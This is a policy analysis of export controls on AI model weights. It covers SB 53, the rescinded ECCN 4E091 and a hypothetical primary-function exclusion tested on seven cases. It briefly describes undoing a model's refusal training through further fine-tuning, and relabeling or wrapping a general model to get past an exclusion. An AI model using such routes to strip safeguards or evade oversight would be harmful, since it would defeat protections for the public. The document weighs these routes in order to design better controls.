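California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, combines criteria of generality and computing power. It defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of frontier models must publish certain information and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

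One of SB 53's criteria is that a model be "designed for generality," so a developer that listed its general assistant's many ordinary functions to qualify for an encryption-style exclusion would help show that the law applies.

SB 53 does allow for cases where a model adds little risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from information a model provides if substantially similar information is already publicly accessible from another source. This is the argument from availability, which does not depend on the model's purpose.

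Rules that combine a computing threshold with a test of generality leave a gap for specialist models. A company could in principle use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model only on biological data, then argue that the rule doesn't apply because the data set was not broad or the model was not designed for generality. Few companies would use that much computing power on a specialist model today, but if one did, the model's focus on biology would be a reason to examine it more carefully.

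### Computing power as a substitute for danger

ECCN 4E091, the short-lived US entry for model weights, relied mainly on computing power. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* summarizes its scope as closed-weight models (those whose developers have not published the weights) that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Exporters would have needed a license to send such a model to any destination, subject to exceptions.

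The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that created the entry, gives several reasons for using computing power to draw the line. Over a decade, leading developers had increased the computing power used to train their largest models by many orders of magnitude, which partly explained the models' improved capabilities. BIS also thought that the risks of theft and diversion might be most acute for the largest and most advanced models. It controlled the weights because they are the hardest part to replace. Basic designs and supporting code are often public or easier to reconstruct, while training new weights requires a large cluster of chips.

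A threshold based on computing power also has practical advantages. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins, and so before anyone can test what the model will do. Two officials who count the operations should get about the same answer, but they might never agree on the main purpose of ChatGPT. A developer also cannot bring a model below the threshold by describing it differently in its marketing.

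BIS described personalized tutoring, better climate modeling and more productive drug companies as potential benefits of the models, and wanted foreign companies to have access to these benefits. It took them into account when deciding who should receive a model. Officials were also to consider the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security measures. A largely beneficial purpose made BIS more willing to grant some licenses, but did not take the model off the list.

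The main weakness of the computing-power criterion is that a model can gain hazardous capabilities with relatively little computing power. BIS warned that a model trained on data about chemicals or biological sequences could help people without expertise make weapons. Such a specialist model might need far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, in which case 4E091 would not have covered it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, addressed this by setting the threshold for reporting to the government at 10²⁶ operations for models in general and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold depended on the model's field, so it was partly a function test.

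A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. If the leading developers use four times as much computing power each year, a threshold that only the largest model reaches this year will be one-sixteenth of what the largest model uses in two years, and many ordinary models will exceed it. Developers also learn to get the same performance from less training, so some models below the threshold will be able to do what only models above it once could. Even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the attack demonstration behind the June letter.

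Counting training operations also leaves out the computing power used to run a finished model. Mythos Preview might well have found neither of its codebreaking results if its operators had stopped after the first hour. A government therefore cannot tell from a model's training alone what a well-funded user could do with it.

The exclusion for published weights matched the EAR's usual treatment of published technology. Oddly, a company would have needed permission to send its weights to one customer abroad but not to release them to the whole world. The exclusion can be defended on the ground that controlling public files is futile, but a control could still work up to the moment of publication.

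Exporters never had to comply with entry 4E091. BIS had set a compliance date of May 15, 2025, but announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the entry on November 19, 2026. 日本時事新聞 reports that BIS said license requirements based on destination and end use would address transfers of weights more effectively. The June letter to Anthropic had already relied partly on an end-use rule.

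BIS still measures computing power, but its new threshold for data centers uses TPP, which measures how fast a group of chips can work rather than how much work went into a particular model. 日本時事新聞 calculates that 12 million TPP equals 2,500 chips that just reach 4,800 TPP, one of BIS's criteria for an advanced AI chip. Using 8-bit numbers, these chips can together perform at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At full speed, they would need a little over two years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in the old entry, but only about 11 weeks to reach the EU's 10²⁵. The new threshold can therefore affect customers whose models would have been well below the old one. It also covers computing power used to run models, which the old entry did not cover.

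China's Announcement No. 48, a draft from October 2026, combines thresholds with a separate entry for offensive cyber capability. In principle, listing a capability separately is a good way to cover a dangerous model that took little computing power to train. But officials would have trouble separating offensive from defensive skill, and an entry for cyberattacks might not cover a model that was unexpectedly good at designing toxins.

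### What breadth does in each rule

A developer who cited these rules as precedents for exempting a general-purpose model would find little support in them.

| Rule | What decides whether it applies | Effect of having many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US recommender exemption, 2026 | AI designed and used only to rank, filter or recommend | Loses the exemption |
| US geospatial software control, 2020 (apparently lapsed) | Special design for one task, plus four features | Tends to keep software outside the control |
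| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Ability to perform a wide range of tasks | Brings the model under the rules |
| EU Council text, 2022 (not adopted) | Possible high-risk uses that the provider has not excluded | Makes coverage more likely |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Design for generality and more than 10²⁶ operations | Necessary for coverage |
| ECCN 4E091, 2025 (rescinded) | Unpublished weights and more than 10²⁶ operations | No direct effect |

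Only the geospatial control in the table favored broad products, because BIS wanted to control a single type of tool. 4E091 did not depend on breadth, but it would still have applied mostly to general-purpose models, because developers use the most computing power on them.

The developer could fairly reply that the European and Californian rules are poor precedents for an export control. They mostly require companies to document, test and report, which a company can do while still selling its model, whereas a license requirement can stop a sale. It makes sense to apply heavy restrictions more narrowly than light duties, so a government could consistently regulate every general-purpose model at home and require an export license for very few.

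That is a good argument for a narrow export control, but the control could be narrow without depending on primary function. In the 2018 law behind US export controls, Congress already called for controls to focus on core technologies "capable of being used to pose a serious national security threat", a passage that the Bureau of Industry and Security quoted when it created 4E091. Under that wording, officials should not control most AI models, because most could not pose such a threat, whatever people mainly use them for.

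## A draft exclusion for AI models, tested on cases

A government that wanted a narrow export control on AI could still add a primary-function exclusion to it. The clause below is an illustration written for this report, and no government or developer has proposed it. It uses the three conditions of Note 4 and would apply to a hypothetical control-list entry covering every model trained with more than a modest amount of computing power. Nearly every model would exceed that threshold and need the exclusion, just as nearly every product with modern encryption exceeds the 56-bit key length.

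> This entry does not apply to an item that consists of, contains or uses an AI model and that meets all of the following conditions:
>
> (a) The item's primary function or set of functions is not any of the following: (1) protecting, testing or attacking computers, networks or cryptography; (2) designing or modifying proteins, organisms or toxic chemicals; (3) designing nuclear weapons or missiles.
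>
> (b) Any hazardous capability of the item is limited to supporting that primary function or set of functions.
>
> (c) When necessary, the exporter will, on request, give details of the item to the authority in its country so that the authority can check conditions (a) and (b).

Condition (a) follows Note 4 in listing fields of work instead of harms. "Information security" covers a firewall as well as a codebreaking tool, so officials don't have to decide whether a product serves good or bad ends. The list leaves out general assistance, although Note 4 includes computers. This omission gives the developer of a general-purpose model its best chance of qualifying for the exclusion, because the model would fail immediately if general assistance were listed.

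Read literally, condition (b) would never disqualify a model whose function is assistance, because everything such a model can do supports that function. In the cases below, a hazardous capability therefore counts as limited only if the buyer can't readily direct it to other ends.

The draft follows the 2009 wording, which was slightly stricter than today's. When BIS replaced Note 4, it wrote in the Federal Register (2017) that the scope stayed the same, except that the entry no longer covered "certain non-primary function uses of encryption". For example, a built-in phone no longer brings a car under control if the phone would not be controlled on its own. This change would rarely help an AI product, because a leading model would be controlled on its own.

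### Seven cases

A speech transcription model turns recordings into text. Transcription is not a listed field, so the model meets condition (a). It also meets (b) because it has none of the hazardous capabilities the draft covers, and a data sheet and a short demonstration would satisfy (c), so the exclusion applies. The European Commission likewise treats such a model as too narrow to be general-purpose. An intelligence service could use the model to search millions of intercepted phone calls, but adding surveillance to the listed fields would not change the result, because surveillance is not the primary function of an ordinary transcription model.

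The second case is a chat product that runs on a leading general model and answers questions from a shop's customers about their deliveries. Its purpose is as obvious as that of BIS's car-repair app, so it meets (a). Whether it meets (b) depends on what the buyer receives. If the vendor keeps the model on its own servers and the product rejects questions about anything else, the shop gets little more than a way to answer delivery questions. But if the vendor ships the weights with the product, the shop receives the whole model. BIS counts encryption that an item contains but never uses, so an unused ability to write exploits would presumably count too. That ability doesn't support answering delivery questions, so the product fails (b).

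A protein-design model fails condition (a), because designing proteins is a listed field. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper that proposes a screening tool for biological designs, reports that these models now produce working proteins built on backbones that do not occur in nature, which is a reason to list the field. But the listing also covers a company that designs enzymes for detergent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that the same models speed up work on vaccines, antitoxins and diagnostics, and that suppressing them indiscriminately would give up value "that is itself a form of biosecurity".

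Drafters could list only the design of toxins and pathogens, or make an exception for medicines. Note 4 had exceptions for entertainment and medical records, and the current encryption entry keeps them in a technical note. With such a change, the detergent company's model would meet (a). It might still fail (b), because the user chooses which protein to design, and a model that is good enough at designing enzymes may also be good at designing toxins.

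The draft also works poorly for biology because it judges each item separately. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models use protein-design tools, suggests that leading general models can lower the barriers to protein design by looking up information, identifying suitable tools and running them directly. Condition (a) would catch the specialist tool but not the general assistant that makes it usable by people who could not have run it themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly concludes that the added capability depends on how the model interacts with the user's expertise, access to DNA synthesis and laboratories, and the quality of screening. An official cannot learn about these other factors from a product description, which covers only the model.

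A coding model meets (a), because programming is not a listed field. A small model that completes lines of code would probably meet (b) as well. A leading model would not, because it can find and exploit security flaws, and the user decides whose software it examines. A product line could therefore lose the exclusion from one version to the next even though its purpose stays the same. Unlike a maker that knowingly changes a learning laptop by giving it access to the whole web, a developer whose coding model gets better at programming may not realize until much later that the model has also become good at breaking into computers.

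The fifth case is a leading general model with safeguards. It meets (a) only because the draft leaves general assistance off the list. Meeting (b) depends on whether the safeguards limit the capability or only hide it, and the encryption entry offers a useful standard. In eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026), an online edition of the regulations, the entry covers encryption that "can be activated by any means other than secure" activation. The version that the Export Law Blog quoted in 2017 did not include those words. By this standard, a safeguard would count only if the buyer needed something like a secret key to remove it. A buyer with the weights can undo refusal training by training the model a little more, so the exported model fails (b).

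The case for excluding a hosted version is stronger because its users can't switch off the screening. But BIS has said in past opinions that using software remotely is not an export, so the developer of a hosted model might not need the exclusion.

The same model's weights without safeguards get the same result because they also fail (b), a little more obviously. They still meet (a), since removing the refusals does not change what the model is for. If the developer offered this version to security teams, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, it would fail (a) too. Under the draft, safeguards on exported weights therefore do not change the result, even though they stop some users.

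The last case is a general model that a company has trained further on wiring regulations and sells to electricians. It meets (a) but fails (b), because the extra training adds knowledge of wiring without removing the model's other abilities.

BIS treated further training similarly in the notes to 4E091, the former entry for model weights. A model derived from a published one stayed outside the entry unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. The two figures are the same for a model at the entry's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. BIS evidently thought that modest extra training did not make an uncontrolled model controlled, and it would be odd if the same amount could remove a controlled model from the entry.

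| Case | Outcome under the draft | Condition that decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech transcription model | Excluded | (a): transcription is not a listed field |
| Customer-service product on a leading general model | Excluded if the vendor hosts the model and restricts the product; controlled if the weights come with it | (b) |
| Protein-design model | Controlled | (a): a listed field |
| Coding model | Excluded if weak; controlled if it can find and exploit flaws well | (b) |
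| Leading general model with safeguards, exported as weights | Controlled | (b) |
| The same weights without safeguards | Controlled | (b), and also (a) if sold for security work |
| General model further trained for electricians | Controlled | (b) |

The supporting-function condition, (b), decides five of the seven cases. Clif Burns thought that the encryption version "never seemed to apply to much of anything". The difference arises largely because the draft leaves general assistance off the list in condition (a). The encryption rule's list includes "computer", so the most versatile products fail (a) before anyone reaches (b). Under the draft, those products pass (a), and an official then has to find out what they can do.

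### Who judges, and on what evidence

Under the 2010 rule, the exporter alone decides whether Note 4 covers its product. If it decides that Note 4 does, it has no encryption filings to make, because those duties apply to items inside the encryption category. *Flow Chart Decision Tree 59A* (2014), from ICPA, an association of trade-compliance professionals, indirectly supports this reading. It lists eight filings, reviews and waiting periods for certain satellite-navigation receivers, which also fall outside the encryption category, and marks all eight "NO".

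Products that remain in the category get more scrutiny than excluded ones, even when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers them less sensitive. *Annual self-classification*, from BIS, explains that companies using one part of License Exception ENC must report their products every year, unless they have submitted them for official classification. Under the 2010 rule, companies gave six facts about each product, including its name, manufacturer, ECCN and a type chosen from a list of 49. BIS learns little from such a report, but it at least learns that the product exists. It may never hear of a product whose maker has decided that it is excluded.

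Condition (c) was meant to compensate for this by letting officials ask for details. It seems to have mattered little. When BIS explained in 2017 what had replaced Note 4, it accounted for conditions (a) and (b) but did not mention (c). The current list keeps a promise to supply details in its note on mass-market products, but not in the four product descriptions that replaced Note 4. Officials can presumably still request a company's export records.

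The details were always simple. ICPA's *2019 Encryption Questionnaire Template* (2019), a form companies can use to collect them, has a space for what the product is designed to do, a request for a data sheet in "layman's terms, if possible", and a yes-or-no box for whether the product's primary purpose is information security. A vending machine manufacturer could complete this part in five minutes, and an official could check the answers by looking at the machine.

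A model has no visible purpose to check, so the authority would need other evidence. Marketing is the closest substitute because it describes what a product is for, but the developer writes it and can quickly change it. Marketing would help mostly in cases that are already clear, such as a model that its developer advertises for breaking into networks.

Training data is better evidence, at least for narrow models. A model trained only on recorded speech and transcripts has had little opportunity to learn virology. But for a model trained on a large part of the web, a description of the data would show only that the model could have learned almost anything. Such a description would not have revealed Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws, which Anthropic did not explicitly train.

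Usage records are weak evidence of the primary function of exported weights. The exporter has to classify the weights before any foreign buyer has used them, and records from the developer's hosted service would show use under safeguards that the buyer can remove.

Of these four kinds of evidence, only capability tests bear directly on condition (b). They are weak evidence on (a), since a model's score on a virology test does not establish what the model is for. They can also overstate or understate the danger. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to dangerous biology requests, describes a gap between how models perform on tests and how much they help people in a real laboratory. A model that scores well might therefore add little danger, though the paper also says that AI could give some real help and that tests need checking against laboratory work. A model may also score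 badly because the testers gave up too soon, since Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours to find the weakness in HAWK.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* leaves open whether anyone can verify a model's capabilities, because digital and biological artifacts are much harder to account for than nuclear material, which inspectors can measure. Condition (c) of the draft clause would therefore have to require much more than a data sheet. Officials would need the weights or full access to them, a description of the training data, the developer's test results, and permission to train the model further to see whether a missing capability came back. Few export agencies could do this work today, and small developers would find it expensive to prepare for.

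A more basic problem is that once a model's weights have been wrongly exported, a right to request details afterward is of little use. If a company wrongly ships 500 refrigerators as excluded, BIS can stop the next shipment, and the 500 have probably done no harm. But if a company wrongly exports one copy of a model's weights, the buyer can duplicate it even if BIS blocks further exports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was already more cautious about some encryption products for a similar reason. In 2010 it let companies classify many finished products themselves but kept a 30-day wait for encryption components, such as chips, software libraries and toolkits, because other companies build these into products that BIS has not seen. Model weights are much more like a toolkit than a finished product such as a refrigerator, so the closer precedent in the encryption rules is review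 before export.

### Relabeling and wrapping

A developer could satisfy condition (a) without changing its model. Suppose it gives a general model a new name and a brochure about insurance claims, then sells the weights as an assistant for insurance adjusters. The "obvious, or main, purpose" is now insurance. Condition (b) should still catch the product, but only if somebody tests it, and no filing prompts anyone to do so. The developer may really be selling to insurers and may sincerely believe that the exclusion applies.

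Makers of physical products can't so easily qualify for an exclusion by mislabeling what they sell. If a company called its firewall a coffee maker, an official could see that it didn't make coffee. But a general-purpose model labeled as an insurance claims tool can handle claims, so an official who tested it on them would find that the label was true. The same would happen if the label said it was for teachers or farmers. The official would have to test the model on something outside its label to discover that it had other uses.

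Wrapping puts a general-purpose model inside a product with a narrow interface. For example, the buyer sees a form for entering insurance claims, but the model's weights are on the buyer's computer, and a competent engineer could run them without the form. The encryption equivalent is Maxwell Smart's shoe phone. Paragraph 5A002.a.4 deals with such products by examining the built-in part separately.

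Elsewhere, the US control list has a simpler rule for firearm parts. Under the eCFR text, a kit of parts that companies customarily sell and export together takes the classification of its most restricted part. The draft could copy this by giving any product the classification of the model inside it, unless the buyer can neither extract the model nor direct it to other tasks. The insurance product containing a leading model's weights would then need a license, while a version that sent claims to the vendor's servers might not.

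This would close the loophole, but it would also burden some legitimate users. A hospital abroad that wanted to run a scheduling assistant on its own machines, perhaps to protect patient privacy, would need a licensed product if the assistant contained a leading model. The vendor might switch to a weaker model, which is arguably what the rule should encourage, since a scheduling assistant does not need to be able to break into networks.

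The kit rule would not help when the buyer does the assembling, because a clause that classifies products at the border can do little about what buyers connect later. A company could export a general model, and the buyer could get a protein-design tool elsewhere and let the model operate it. Each item would be labeled accurately, but neither label would describe the combination. *BioFirewall* notes that design platforms are also beginning to connect directly to automated laboratories, although for now these connections usually perform only mock or dry runs.

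### A capability ceiling

One fix is to deny the exclusion to any model whose measured capability exceeds a ceiling. Drafters could set the ceiling at a fixed score on tests of cyberattack and biology skills, or relative to the capability of models anyone can already download.

Entry 4E091 contained a relative ceiling of this kind. Its notes released a model trained with fewer operations than would be needed, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best published model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". If matching the best published model would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could have exported an unpublished model trained with 2 × 10²⁶, twice the entry's basic threshold. The ceiling was not supposed to fall as training methods improved, so a model would not lose its release because of those improvements.

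Exporters could decide for themselves whether they qualified only if they relied on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise they could ask BIS to classify the model. This was a sensible compromise between letting developers judge alone and reviewing every model, although it depended on somebody publishing the guidance.

The benchmarks were less suitable for controlling hazards, because widely used benchmarks mostly measure general ability. A specialist biology model could score poorly overall and still be dangerous. Drafters could test for specific hazards instead, but they would need to know which ones, and before July 2026 few would have thought of codebreaking. The tests would also have to account for dangerous abilities that a buyer could restore by further training.

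A relative ceiling also requires judging added risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats the added risk from openly released biological models as an open question. An official could find that a new model tests no better than a published one without knowing whether the published one had already made attacks easier.

For the specialist models among the seven cases, the ceiling gives more reasonable results than the draft. The detergent company's protein model could be exempt from control if it proved poor at designing toxins, whatever its field. A leading general model and the electricians' version of it would both stay controlled under a fixed ceiling. Under a relative ceiling, both would no longer be controlled once somebody published an equally capable model.

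But the primary-function test would then have very little effect. Whatever its purpose, a model above the ceiling would need a license, and one below it would add little danger. *BioTIER* describes an index from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that assesses biological AI tools by their capabilities, misuse potential, accessibility and technological maturity. A regulator with reliable information on those four points would hardly need to ask about a tool's main purpose.

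Purpose could still help decide which models to test. Officials could let transcription and weather models through on their descriptions alone and spend their effort on models with broader or more sensitive functions. Wrongly letting a model through would matter less if officials could order tests later, before its weights left the country.

### An exclusion for narrow systems only

The other repair keeps the function test but does not try to cover general-purpose models. The exclusion would apply only to a system that performs one task, or a few closely related ones, outside the listed fields and cannot readily do anything else. The 2026 exemption for recommender systems takes this approach to computing power.

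Drafters could borrow wording from the encryption rules on components of mass-market products. Under those rules, a component gets the finished product's lighter treatment only if its feature set is fixed and not designed or modified to a customer's specification. A similar requirement would deny the exclusion to models that the vendor adapts for each buyer, which are the easiest to relabel.

Narrowness is also fairly easy to check. If an official asks a transcription model how to make a nerve agent, it transcribes the question. An insurance assistant built on a general model might refuse to answer, but it would still respond to the question's meaning, and that alone would suggest that it was not a narrow system. The official doesn't need to know in advance which hazard to look for.

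Of the seven cases, only the transcription model would clearly qualify. The customer-service product would fail if the rule were applied to the model behind it, and so would the electricians' model. A small coding model would be borderline, because programming is one activity that can produce software for nearly any purpose. The list of sensitive fields would also have to stay, because a protein-design model or a program that only writes malware could otherwise qualify as narrow.

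This repair leaves the original test largely intact. It follows the distinction BIS drew between the learning laptop and the ordinary one, and it would spare the makers of many modest products from applying for licenses. But the developer of a general assistant, who had the most to gain from citing the refrigerator as a precedent, would not benefit. Many of the products that qualified would probably also fall under a capability ceiling, so the function test would mainly spare their makers from having to prove that they do.
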